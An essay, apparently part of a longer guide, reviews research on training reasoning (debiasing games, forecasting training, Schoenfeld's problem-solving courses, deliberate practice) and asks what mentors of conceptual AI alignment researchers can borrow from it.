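Mentors would prefer half an hour of training to a graduate degree if it worked as well. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested computer games and instructional videos designed to reduce several biases in one session. In the laboratory experiments, 1,076 people received 30 to 90 minutes of training on three of six biases, according to *Evidence That Training Can Improve Decision Making* (Morewedge, 2019). One of these biases was confirmation bias, the tendency to look mainly for evidence for what one already believes.

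The abstract of *Debiasing Decisions* reports that bias fell immediately by at least 32% with the games and at least 19% with the videos. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% and 19%. People also did better on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered. The games had the advantage of giving players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes. But the experiments compared one kind of training with another, so the percentages may include some improvement that people would have made without either.

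In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether one of the games made any difference when nobody mentioned bias. Their participants were 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. Because of how the training was scheduled, some students played the game before they worked on a business case in a course, and others played it afterwards. In the case, which is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, students decide whether a team should enter a car race. The story and the payoffs make racing look attractive, but the data on past engine failures show that the engine will almost certainly fail.

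Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose to race, by 19% according to the paper's abstract and by 29% according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a summary for general readers. The effect was about as strong in students who had played at least 43 days earlier as in those who had played 11 days earlier. Students who had already played also wrote fewer arguments for racing. This is probably the best evidence that one short session can affect a decision made weeks later in a different setting. But scheduling students isn't the same as assigning them at random, and the result concerns a single decision. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers call for replication in other domains.

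The Good Judgment Project tested training in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, where its volunteers gave probabilities for future events such as elections and treaties. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that a short training module on probability improved accuracy over two years of the contest. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) extended the comparison to four years. Forecasters who received the training, which took less than an hour, had error scores 6 to 11% lower than those in the control condition.

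The score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and what happened, so a smaller score is better. If a forecaster gave an event a 70% probability and it happened, a 10% better score corresponds to having said about 71.5%. This is a small gain on any one question, but the training took less than an hour and helped on questions about many different countries and subjects. For instance, it advised people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, which is useful for almost any subject.

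### Near and far transfer

Researchers often disagree about whether training transfers because they mean different things by "far" transfer. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) tried to fix this with a taxonomy that compares the training and the test on six features of the context: subject matter, physical place, time elapsed, purpose (schoolwork or play, for example), whether people work alone or together, and format, such as writing or speech. A test can be near on some of these and far on others. They also distinguish tests by what the learner has to remember, which can range from carrying out a method they have just been told to use to recalling it unprompted and recognising that it applies.

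This helps explain why the results above differ so much. In the first experiment by Fong and colleagues, trained participants learned a rule, turned the page and read that it might help with many of the problems. Almost nothing varied except the subject matter, and nobody had to recall the rule unprompted. In the telephone survey, the place, the format and the apparent purpose had all changed, and the students had to think of the rule themselves. The *Challenger* case was far in subject matter and fairly far in time, but it was still a classroom exercise. By these standards, going from "optimization" to "goal-directedness" is a near test only while the mentor is still there and little time has passed. A mentee who is alone and halfway through a draft eighteen months later faces a far test in noticing that the word "values" has changed its meaning, even though the subject is still alignment.

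Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only twelve studies that adequately tested whether debiasing training still had an effect at least fourteen days later. Eleven of these used games or videos. Only one of the twelve adequately tested transfer to different tasks and contexts, and it found some indications of transfer. So there is little evidence either way about whether this sort of training transfers widely.

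Older research was more pessimistic. According to Lehman and colleagues, Edward Thorndike trained people in the early twentieth century on tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they got little better at estimating rectangles of other sizes and shapes. Later psychologists found that people who had learned to solve one puzzle did no better on another with the same structure. Lehman and colleagues reply that these researchers studied a small set of rules and never looked at people who spend years in a field and keep finding uses for what it teaches. This seems fair, but it means the optimistic results apply to a kind of training that few mentors can provide.

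A more recent study gives the most encouraging evidence that the benefits of training last. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tested a semester-long class in which students learned rules of good reasoning and then practised them in contexts where people are less likely to apply them correctly. These students showed less bias on four of the five rules than students in philosophy classes without this training. The difference on those four was more than 0.8 standard deviations and lasted up to 16 months. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds in roulette makes black more likely on the next spin.

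An effect of 0.8 is about three times the average in the meta-analysis. It comes from one programme, and students in different classes may differ in other ways, so it shouldn't simply replace the average in a mentor's expectations. But practice in recognising where a rule applies does address a weakness that Fong and colleagues found forty years earlier. They asked people why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5% of students without statistical training mentioned chance. When the traveller had instead picked his dish by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did. The students had some grasp of chance, but they didn't think of it when nothing in the story looked random.

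### The Center for Applied Rationality's study

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking and acting more effectively, is much closer to the alignment community than any of these classes. *Results of a One-Year Longitudinal Study of CFAR Alumni* (2015) compared 135 people's survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. On average, they reported being happier, more satisfied with their lives, more emotionally stable and more conscientious. Their incomes and working hours hadn't changed significantly.

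CFAR had no comparison group, so it can't tell how much of this the workshop caused. The rookie problem applies in reverse. If people tend to sign up for a workshop when their lives are going unusually badly, most of them will be doing better a year later even if the workshop was useless. Some people may also have become more stable and conscientious as they got a year older, and those who got nothing from the workshop may have been less likely to fill in the later survey. Participants' ratings of alignment training programmes have much the same weaknesses.

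This CFAR study didn't focus on the quality of people's reasoning, and that limitation matters even more for judging whether deconfusion can be trained. Someone could become happier and more conscientious while remaining just as confused about what "agent" means.

### Which findings apply to deconfusion

In almost all of these studies, somebody knew the right answer. Four people who scored answers for Fong and colleagues agreed exactly on 86% of them, because they knew which rule the answers were supposed to use. Lehman and colleagues define the right answer to questions like theirs as the one a consensus of experts endorses, and they had discussed many of their questions with such experts. Nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions at first, but they became known within months or so. Even in the problem-solving courses of the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld, where students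 had to find an approach for themselves, a teacher could check the solutions. By contrast, if a mentee proposes a definition of "goal", two good alignment researchers may disagree about whether it is useful, and no event in the following months will settle the disagreement.

The researchers also knew which error they were trying to prevent. Sellier and colleagues explain that the games warn players about a bias, teach them its direction, give them feedback, and coach them extensively. The direction of confirmation bias is obvious, but a definition of "optimization" can be too broad or too narrow, and some mentees formalise too early while others stay vague for too long. A mentor has to find out which error a mentee makes before warning them about its direction. Personal feedback therefore matters at least as much as it does in the games, and is harder to give.

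Despite these differences, one part of deconfusion, looking for cases where one's own definition fails, looks a lot like what the games teach. When Shimi failed to check his formal definition of goal-directedness against the idea it was supposed to capture, he made roughly the same mistake as the students who argued for racing the car. Checking for such failures is a way to avoid confirmation bias, and there is decent evidence that people can get better at avoiding it. These studies offer very little evidence about the other parts, such as choosing a good question or finding a useful frame.

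In the experiment, people who received both a rule and examples did better than those who received only one of them, and this result seems likely to carry over too. A mentor who wants mentees to check a definition against cases before proving anything about it could state this as a rule, explain the reason for it, and work through three definitions from unrelated subjects, one of which fails. It may not matter much that the examples come from outside alignment. Later, the mentor can follow Bishop and colleagues by setting problems in which it isn't obvious that the rule applies, without mentioning the rule.

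How much this helps probably depends on what the mentee can already do. Fong and colleagues chose problems that some untrained people could answer well, and they say the effects of brief training may be limited to such problems. Lehman and colleagues similarly think the most teachable rules are those that people have partly picked up from daily life. Most people sometimes ask for an example, or ask what somebody means by a word, so a mentor can hope to help mentees do this more often and more accurately. There is less reason to expect a short course to enable people to invent a new set of basic terms for a subject, since few have ever done so.

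Training can also make people use a rule where it doesn't belong. Fong and colleagues included problems in which the sample was already large, to see whether trained participants would still complain about its size. Training made little difference on most of these problems, but on three, about 16% of trained participants made the mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained participants. A mentee who has just learned to distrust vague words might start demanding definitions of everything. A mentor can check for this by including a few arguments in which a vague word does no harm, such as "catastrophe" in the argument about the quantilizer, and seeing whether the mentee objects to it.

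## What mathematics teachers learned from Pólya to Schoenfeld

People in those studies mostly had to apply a rule that somebody had taught them. Mathematics teachers have tried to teach students what to do when they have no idea how to start, which is closer to deconfusion. Researchers in this tradition call a task a problem only if the person facing it knows no method for it. Alan Schoenfeld writes in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* (2013) that solving 100 equations in 100 unknowns by hand might take him a very long time, but it isn't a problem for him because he knows how to do it.

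### Pólya's advice

The tradition goes back to *How to Solve It* (1945), in which the mathematician George Pólya divided problem solving into four phases: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out, and looking back at the result. Schoenfeld later used a puzzle that illustrates these phases. Ten people with an average income of $10,000 sit around a table, and each person's income is the average of the incomes of the two people beside them. What could each person earn?

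Understanding the problem means noticing that the condition applies to everybody at once. One possible plan is to look at whoever earns the most. Neither neighbour earns more than this person, so their incomes can average the same amount only if both earn that much. The same then applies to their neighbours, and so on round the table, so everyone earns $10,000. Looking back, one can see that the argument depended on the circle, not on there being ten people. If the people sat in a row and the condition didn't apply to the two at the ends, incomes could rise steadily from one end to the other.

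People usually get stuck on devising a plan, and Pólya offers a lot of advice about it. They can solve a simpler problem first (say, with three people at the table), look for a related problem they have already solved, restate the unknown, draw a figure, or work backwards from the goal. These suggestions are called heuristics because they often help but guarantee nothing. Pólya thought that if teachers asked students questions like these whenever it came naturally, the students would eventually discover how to use them.

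### Why the early courses disappointed

Mathematicians who read Pólya felt he had described what they do. But Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) reviews studies of whether teaching Pólya's heuristics helped students, and reports poor results. Two studies, from 1967 and 1973, found that students didn't carry these supposedly general heuristics over to new areas of mathematics. Others found that students who used more heuristics did slightly better on tests, which may only mean that stronger students use more of them. In 1979, Edward Begle concluded that strategies depend so often on the particular problem and student that it was far too simplistic to look for a few that everyone should learn. Researchers in artificial intelligence also admired Pólya but found his advice too informal to build on.

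Schoenfeld argued that Pólya's descriptions let people recognise a strategy in a solution, but lack the detail that someone new to the strategy needs to carry it out. For example, he showed that the advice to examine special cases means something different in each of three problems.

The first problem asks for a formula for the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + ... + n/(n+1)!, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Here the useful special cases are n = 1, 2 and 3, which give sums of 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24. Each sum falls short of 1 by 1/(n+1)!, so one can guess the formula 1 − 1/(n+1)! and then prove it.

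The second problem is to find how the roots of a polynomial (the values of x that make it zero) change when its coefficients are written in reverse order. Working through n = 1, 2, 3 again, with general coefficients, can lead to a lot of messy algebra, so it is better to pick a polynomial that factors easily. For example, x² − 5x + 6 has roots 2 and 3, and the reversed polynomial, 6x² − 5x + 1, has roots 1/2 and 1/3. This suggests that each root turns into its reciprocal.

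The third problem is to decide whether a sequence converges if it starts from any two numbers and each later number is the average of the two before it. This time it helps to start from 0 and 1, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and so on, approaching 2/3. Other starting numbers only shift and stretch this sequence, so it always converges to the point two thirds of the way from the first number to the second.

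A student who has learned to "examine special cases" on the first problem could easily try the wrong cases on the second and decide the advice is useless. Schoenfeld says Pólya's names refer to families of strategies, and that there are at least a dozen ways to create an easier related problem. He thought teachers should identify the main strategies in each family and teach them one by one.

Schoenfeld complains that textbooks show students a strategy, such as looking for a pattern, then set exercises on it and test them on it. The students always know which strategy to use, so they follow a recipe and don't learn how to approach an unfamiliar problem. A strategy has to be narrow enough for students to carry out, but they also have to practise deciding when to use it.

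### An experiment with seven students

Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested whether naming problem-solving strategies helps students, or whether they pick the strategies up from seeing enough solutions. He recruited seven advanced science and mathematics students at Berkeley. All seven took a test of five problems, with up to 20 minutes for each, while thinking aloud. Over the next two weeks, they worked on the same 20 problems and saw the same solutions. Four of them, chosen at random, also got a list of five strategies and notes on each solution showing where a strategy was used. All seven then took a second test with new problems.

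Together, the trained students solved 4 of 20 problems on the first test and 13 of 20 on the second. The three untrained students solved 5 of 15 both times. Each trained student gained at least two problems and no untrained student gained more than one, a split that would happen by chance one time in 35. But two of the trained students, who had solved none on the first test, solved two each on the second, the same number as two of the untrained students.

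Their attempts show more than the scores do. One problem was to prove that for positive numbers p, q, r and s, the product (p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) divided by pqrs is at least 16. This becomes easy if one considers a similar problem with fewer variables. For one variable, (p² + 1)/p is at least 2, because p² + 1 − 2p equals (p − 1)², which can't be negative. Multiplying four such inequalities gives 16. Three of the four trained students solved it. Two of the untrained students got lost in algebra. The third saw the right approach within seconds and nearly finished. She said afterwards she had noticed that when a practice problem had many variables, the solution started with one or two.

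She was the exception. In another problem, students had to find how many subsets a set of n elements has, which one can guess from small sets (2, 4 and 8 subsets for one, two and three elements). All four trained students solved it, but no untrained student even tried small sets. The untrained students still remembered the practice problems well enough to quote some of them almost word for word afterwards.

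Training in two of the strategies (arguing by contradiction and setting subgoals) made no clear difference. Schoenfeld decided that "subgoals" was another label for a whole class of skills, and that it had been naive to expect five practice problems to teach them.

The second test also gave the students help that they wouldn't have in ordinary life. Every five minutes, the experimenter told them to stop, take a breath and look over their work, and told the trained students to look over the list of strategies too. One trained student had the list in front of her and knew how to use the fewer-variables strategy, but she kept calculating until the first interruption. She then consulted the list and solved the problem a few minutes later. The students had learned how to use the strategies but not when to use them, and Schoenfeld admits that a number of problems would have gone unsolved without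 the interruptions.

### Noticing that an approach isn't working

Schoenfeld's later courses therefore spent much of their time on monitoring, or keeping track of whether one's approach is working. He had videotaped more than a hundred attempts by college and high school students at unfamiliar problems. To compare attempts, he drew timelines showing when the students were reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan or checking. In a typical attempt, two students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it for the full 20 minutes, although they clearly weren't making progress. When he asked how the approach would have helped them, they couldn't say. About 60% of the attempts went like this.

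The timeline of a mathematician working on a difficult problem looked very different. He spent more than half of his time trying to make sense of the problem, and he kept commenting on his progress, saying for example that he didn't know exactly where to start. He remembered fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students did and had plenty of bad ideas, but he dropped those ideas before they took up much time.

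In Schoenfeld's classes, students spent about a third of the time working on problems in groups of three or four. He walked around and might at any moment ask a group three questions:

- What exactly are you doing?
- Why are you doing it?
- How does it help you?

At first, the students usually didn't know how to answer Schoenfeld's questions. Once they realised that he would keep asking, they began to discuss their answers in advance, and by the end of the term this had become a habit. Schoenfeld warns that the habit takes most of a semester to develop.

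Schoenfeld describes two students who, after taking his course, started a problem with an unfounded assumption. They noticed it within a few minutes, then spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations before one of them said that they weren't getting anywhere and should start again. Their first two choices were bad, but they had time left for a third try and soon found a solution. After the course, students pursued their first idea no matter what in fewer than 20% of attempts, and they solved more problems.

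This is a large change, but there was no comparison group of students who spent the semester on something else, and Schoenfeld both designed and taught the course. He calls the result an "existence proof" that the right instruction can make students better at solving problems. That seems about right, but it doesn't show how often other teachers would succeed. He also reports a study in which Frank Lester and colleagues taught monitoring to two seventh-grade classes for about 16 hours over 12 weeks. They found it hard for a teacher to monitor, help and set an example at once, especially when students were struggling with the basic mathematics.

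Schoenfeld also measured change by having students sort problems instead of solving them. In 1982, he and Herrmann asked students to sort mathematical problems by similarity before and after an intensive month-long course, and compared the results with how experts sorted them. Before the course, students grouped problems by the words and objects in them. Afterwards, they sorted more like the experts, by the principle or method that would solve them. For instance, the sum of factorials and the question about subsets look unrelated, but trying small values of n helps with both. Since the same students sorted the problems twice, the change can't be due to experts being cleverer than novices, as a difference between the two groups might be.

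However, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to replicate a famous sorting study in physics often fail, because whether experts sort differently from novices depends heavily on the problems chosen. A teacher who uses the wrong problems in a sorting task could therefore miss a real improvement.

### Whether the results hold up

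In *Explizites oder implizites Heurismentraining* (2014), Rott and Gawlick repeated the 1979 experiment with 28 trainee mathematics teachers in Germany. They replaced three of the strategies, left out the five-minute interruptions, and added a group that took both tests without any training. They also gave both training groups the problems in the same order. In the original, the trained students had practised one strategy at a time while the others worked through a mixture, so the order could have caused some of the difference. The new training took only three sessions.

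On tests worth about 40 points, the nine students who learned the strategies explicitly rose from an average of 12.8 to 16.7. The ten who saw only the problems and solutions went from 11.5 to 11.1, and the nine without training fell from 16.0 to 12.1, probably partly because the second test was harder. Rott and Gawlick estimate the advantage of explicit over implicit training at about 0.8 standard deviations. The advantage over no training is larger, but the untrained group started with the highest scores, so part of its fall may be regression to the mean.

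This supports Schoenfeld's claim that naming the strategies helps, even without the interruptions. But a gain of four points equals between half a problem and one problem, whereas the gain in 1979 was about two problems. Rott and Gawlick also gave points for steps such as drawing a suitable sketch, so a student they had told to draw sketches could score higher without getting closer to a solution.

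There is less evidence on whether the benefit lasts. Neither experiment tested the students again months later, and Rott and Gawlick recommend an additional test in future studies. They also describe several longer school programmes. In one, which ran for five months in two Israeli eighth-grade classes without a control group, students who used more heuristics also gained more in mathematics.

Lesh and Zawojewski (2007), in *Problem Solving and Modeling*, argue that attempts to find and teach strategies that work for every kind of problem have proved insufficient. This doesn't count much against Schoenfeld's narrower strategies, but it suggests that a mentor shouldn't expect a list of general advice to help much.

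### What a deconfusion mentor can use

The three questions apply almost unchanged to alignment research. A mentee who spends weeks proving theorems about a score for how much a system "reasons about the real world" could probably say what they were doing, and perhaps why, but would struggle to say what they would do with the theorems. A mentor can ask all three questions at every meeting, but should expect it to take months before mentees ask themselves. Monitoring matters at least as much here as in mathematics, since mentees mostly work alone, without anyone checking on them every few minutes.

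The point about families of strategies probably carries over too. "Look for a counterexample" covers several strategies, and the attacks on definitions of "reasoning about the real world" used more than one of them. One is to check a case that clearly fits, as Soares did with ancient humans. Another is to look for a system that causes the trouble without meeting the definition, like the chess program that exploits a bug. When the definition is a numerical score, a third is to look for two cases that it ranks in the wrong order, like the weather program and the hunter-gatherer. A mentor could teach these separately, with a few examples of each, and then give students definitions to attack without saying which strategy will work. Nobody has tested whether this helps, and these may not be the best strategies to teach. Schoenfeld could find his by studying a huge stock of solved problems, but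 conceptual alignment research has far fewer.

Mathematics teachers have also learned that one faulty step can cause many of a student's wrong answers. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, describes a study by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton of 1,325 students who took a 15-question subtraction test. They found that 107 of the students used the same faulty procedure for borrowing from a zero, and gave wrong answers to all six questions that required borrowing from a zero. A teacher who looked only at these students' scores would have seen 60%. Explaining subtraction to them again would probably have achieved little, because they only needed one step corrected. Similarly, a mentor who compares several of a mentee's failed definitions might find that they all fail in the same way, for instance by leaving out everything that isn't a person or a computer.

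In another study that Schoenfeld describes, 17 engineers tried to write an equation for the statement that for every four people who bought sandwiches, five bought hamburgers. Only nine got it right. The next day, given a similar statement, all 17 wrote a correct computer program to calculate the number of beer drinkers from the number of people drinking hard liquor. People can read an equation as a sort of picture, with four sandwiches on one side and five hamburgers on the other, but a program has to calculate something. A mentor might get a similar benefit by asking a mentee to write down the steps for deciding whether a new case meets a definition.

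Other parts of this research apply less well to deconfusion. Schoenfeld points out that he chose the problems, that the goal stayed fixed, and that people worked for only a short time. A deconfusion mentee often has to find the problem first, and the goal may change when a definition fails. The students could also learn from solutions, but a mentee working on an open confusion has none to read. vEnhance points out in *On choosing exercises* (2020) that people who train for mathematics contests attempt a problem, then read the solution to see what they missed, and so improve their intuitions before the next one.

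It is also harder to tell when to give up. Schoenfeld's students could drop an approach after eight and a half minutes without losing much, because they knew the problem had a solution and that they would probably recognise it. A mentee who has spent two months on an unclear idea may be wasting their time, or may be keeping it vague on purpose, as Scott Garrabrant does. If the mentor keeps asking how it helps, the mentee may abandon a good idea just because they can't yet say what it is good for.

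## Designing practice when feedback is scarce

People training for mathematics contests can read a solution soon after each attempt. Psychologists who study expertise think people need such quick feedback to improve, and their work suggests which parts of deconfusion a mentee can practise.

### What good practice requires

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) introduced the term "deliberate practice" for activities that a teacher designs to improve someone's performance. Its conditions for such practice come from research on learning. Learners have to make an effort to improve, work on tasks that suit what they already know, get immediate and informative feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses their errors, sets exercises on the weak parts and decides when to move on to something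 harder.

According to Ericsson and colleagues, even highly motivated people improve very little without adequate feedback. Ordinary work doesn't help much, because mistakes have serious consequences and people stick to methods they know. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter gets 5 to 15 pitches, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice, the same batter can face several hundred pitches.

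Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found to their surprise that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert's environment has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, which they call high validity, and the expert needs prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. For example, experienced nurses can tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. Nobody can learn to predict individual share prices from public information in this way, because prices already reflect any cue that works.

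An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he went on feeling that way.

### How much practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants to see how closely performance tracks the amount of practice. Practice explained 12% of the variance in performance between people. The share was 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and below 1% in the professions. It was also higher for predictable activities such as running (24%) than for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%).

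Conceptual alignment research seems more like a profession than like chess, and the figure for professions looks discouraging, but it comes from only seven results, with 321 people. A low figure also doesn't show that practice is useless. If everyone in a group has practised for about the same time, practice can't explain why some are better, even if all of them needed it. A high figure can overstate the effect of practice, since people who are good at something may practise more because they enjoy succeeding.

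Anders Ericsson thought the analysis counted the wrong activities. Ericsson (2016) criticised a later analysis of sports by Macnamara and others, which used the same search procedure, for leaving out two studies in which coach-led training was associated with much better performance. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reanalysed the 2014 data, excluding studies that didn't meet stricter criteria for practice and for measuring performance. Practice then explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurements. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, questioned whether Ericsson's view is viable as a testable theory.

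A mentor doesn't need to settle this, because Ericsson's higher figures come from fields where researchers can measure performance reproducibly, and conceptual alignment research isn't one of them. Ericsson and Harwell also reserve the term "deliberate practice" for training under a teacher who knows methods that have been shown to work. They call it purposeful practice when people design their own exercises without such a teacher, and naive practice when people merely do the activity. Nobody has shown which methods work for deconfusion, so a mentee can do purposeful practice at best.

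### The conditions applied to deconfusion

Effort is probably the easiest condition to meet, since most people who seek out this work care about it. But people can sustain demanding practice for only a limited time each day, so time spent on exercises takes away from a mentee's best hours for research.

Some parts of deconfusion meet the next requirement, that the subskill be well defined. "Find a case that this definition gets wrong" is specific enough to practise, but "Find a better concept of agency" isn't. Ericsson and Harwell say that trainees must be able to imagine the goal, as a violinist can imagine how a passage should sound before she can play it. A mentee can't do this with a clear concept of agency, because anyone who could imagine it in enough detail would already have it.

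Mentors can find roughly the right difficulty by trial and error. Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* (2022) rates a few dozen tasks from one to three stars for difficulty, but Ngo warns that the ratings may be far off because he hasn't tried them all. A mentor who asks a mentee to find flaws in definitions can start with obvious flaws and make them subtler once the mentee finds most of them.

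The biggest weakness of deconfusion practice is its lack of feedback. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi complains that even established researchers get little feedback on the online Alignment Forum, and newcomers get almost none. The main alternative is to ask other researchers, but beginners usually don't know any. A commenter on Ngo's list wanted to develop new concepts, but worried that terms other people took for granted, such as "objective" and "reward", would crowd them out. They described working on this alone as "slow and feedback-impoverished".

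The people who could give the commenter feedback might also pass on the concepts the commenter was trying to escape. Shimi had the same worry about mentors who train newcomers in their own research directions, so he planned Refine, a three-month programme for new conceptual researchers, around a generalist mentor who would discuss each idea's assumptions and limits without steering people towards an existing approach.

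Some judgements in deconfusion get prompt and valid feedback. Anyone can check a mentee's claim that a definition exempts the weather program, but a claim that a concept will help people align a system that doesn't exist yet can't be checked for years, if ever. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals with a similar mixture of skills, such as auditors who are good at judging accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They warn that professionals' confidence in the tasks they do well can spread to the tasks they do poorly. A mentee who has become very good at breaking definitions may likewise feel qualified to say which research directions are hopeless.

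Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to confirm it. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true. Something similar could happen in a small research field. Suppose a senior researcher praises a mentee's idea. The mentee gets funding to pursue it because of that praise, and others write about it because it is funded. The funding and the attention look like evidence that the researcher has good taste, but a bad idea would have received them too.

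Finally, a learner needs a coach who has the skill. Ericsson and colleagues cite a review by Benjamin Bloom in which students randomly assigned a tutor outperformed students in ordinary classes by two standard deviations. Those students were learning established material, so their tutors could check their work. Few people have produced clarifications that other alignment researchers use, and those who have may not agree about a mentee's work.

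Even a skilled mentor may be unable to explain the skill. The nurses who could recognise infections couldn't at first say how they did it. Researchers interviewed them about particular babies, identified the cues they had used and built a course for new nurses around them. Some of the cues weren't yet in the medical literature. A mentee could interview a mentor in the same way, asking what made them suspicious of a particular definition they abandoned and what they tried next. But the researchers could compare the nurses' cues with what happened to the babies, whereas a mentor's cues may only reflect what that mentor dislikes.

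### Two trials a year or 150

The need for repetition conflicts with the need for valid feedback. As a hypothetical example, if a mentor could judge a research question only after six months of work on it, a mentee would get two trials a year, compared with about 150 from doing three short exercises a week.

Suppose the mentee wants to know whether to list cases before or after proposing a definition. Even if the difference is big, with the better habit succeeding 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, the mentee would have to try each about 95 times to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. That would take 95 years if the mentee tested the habits on research questions, or about fifteen months on exercises.

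But after fifteen months, the mentee would know only which habit is better for the exercises. If the exercises are short and reward quick answers, that habit might be the worse one for research, and after 190 trials the mentee would be wrongly confident in it. A batter has less of this problem because a pitch in practice is very similar to a pitch in a game.

The calculation also understates how much feedback research gives, because it counts only success and failure. A commenter on Raymond Arnold's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), an essay about thinking exercises, points out that feedback can be fast or slow, noisy or clean, and rich or poor. Forecasters, for example, wait a long time to learn only whether an event happened, but they can learn more if they wrote out their reasoning beforehand. Similarly, mentees who write down at the start why a question seems promising can see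 after six months which of their reasons was wrong.

So it makes sense to practise the checkable parts often and use the slow feedback from research to see whether the practice is helping. Several kinds of exercise could fill the three weekly slots. One is the framing practicum, in which learners look for new examples of an abstract pattern.

### Problems with hidden answers

Practising on questions that already have answers can give quick feedback. Arnold, who works on forum software, used *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that require little formal mathematics. He tried to reach 95% confidence in an answer before checking it, then thought about how he could have solved the puzzle better. He graded himself partly on the answer but mostly on whether he had learned something about how to think. He also asked whether he was getting better at the puzzles in general and at his job.

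In a classic puzzle of this sort, a boat carrying a heavy stone floats in a swimming pool. If someone drops the stone into the pool, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? It falls, because the stone on board makes the boat displace water equal to the stone's weight, while on the bottom it displaces only its own volume, which is less water. Many people answer that the level stays the same because the stone displaces water either way. A mentee who reasons like this has confused two senses of "displaces water", which is the same kind of mistake as confusing two senses of "optimization", and finds out within minutes.

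Arnold had tested his approach for only a couple of weeks and said it was too early to tell whether it worked, but he sketched a good way to find out. Over a few months, a large group would work through hard problems from several unrelated fields in random order, so some people would get a given problem early and others late. If those who got it late did better, the earlier practice had probably helped. A control group would show how well people do without the programme. Participants would also predict, as they worked, whether their current approach would succeed. The test would measure transfer to new fields, but only for problems with known answers.

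Another commenter on Arnold's essay doubted that such practice suits a young science. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like most naturalists, that species were permanent, and it is hard to see what feedback would have prompted him to question this. Practice on puzzles also skips the work of finding the question, and the commenter feared that a culture of quick feedback would push people to formalise their ideas too early. Arnold replied that he was proposing a way to train people, not a standard for judging research. He thought people were already moving towards work with clear feedback because such work made it easier to show that they were doing something, and he wanted success in more open-ended work to depend less on luck.

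The commenter seems right that physics puzzles don't teach people to find questions, but they might still teach them to notice when a word's meaning has changed. A mentor could also choose puzzles in which the question itself is misleading. In one exercise, Ngo asks readers to predict the result of an old study before they look. Researchers divided insects into groups and selected for smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. In a well-known experiment of this kind with flour beetles, the beetles in the smaller groups ate more of the eggs and young. A mentee who predicted restraint learns that selecting for small groups isn't the same as selecting for restraint, which is directly relevant to alignment.

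Ngo also asks readers to rederive existing alignment results. One three-star task concerns HCH, Paul Christiano's attempt to formalise a person's considered judgement by imagining someone who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Readers have to reconstruct a later version of Christiano's, which can compute much more, from a description of what it can do. This is close to real research, and a mentee who gets stuck can see afterwards which step was missing. But the exercise can't train people to decide whether a result is worth having, because somebody has already decided that. Alignment also has few results settled enough to use in such exercises.

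Keeping the answers hidden is difficult in practice. At a commenter's request, Ngo moved the words "Before reading his post" in front of the link to the post so that eager readers wouldn't click first. A mentee who has read widely will already have seen many of the answers. The reference answer may not be the only good one, so a mentor should consider a mentee's different answer before marking it wrong.

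### Predictions about mentors and plans

A mentee can also get feedback from real research sooner by making predictions about it. Before a meeting, the mentee writes down the objections they expect from the mentor and how likely each one is, then compares the list with what the mentor says. This takes five minutes, and the mentee learns the same day how accurate the predictions were.

The danger is that the mentee learns what the mentor likes. If the mentor dislikes mathematics, for example, the mentee will get better at predicting this dislike and may stop proposing formal definitions, even good ones. Predicting the specific counterexample the mentor will give should help, because the mentee can check whether it works. A second mentor with different tastes would also help, if the mentee can find one.

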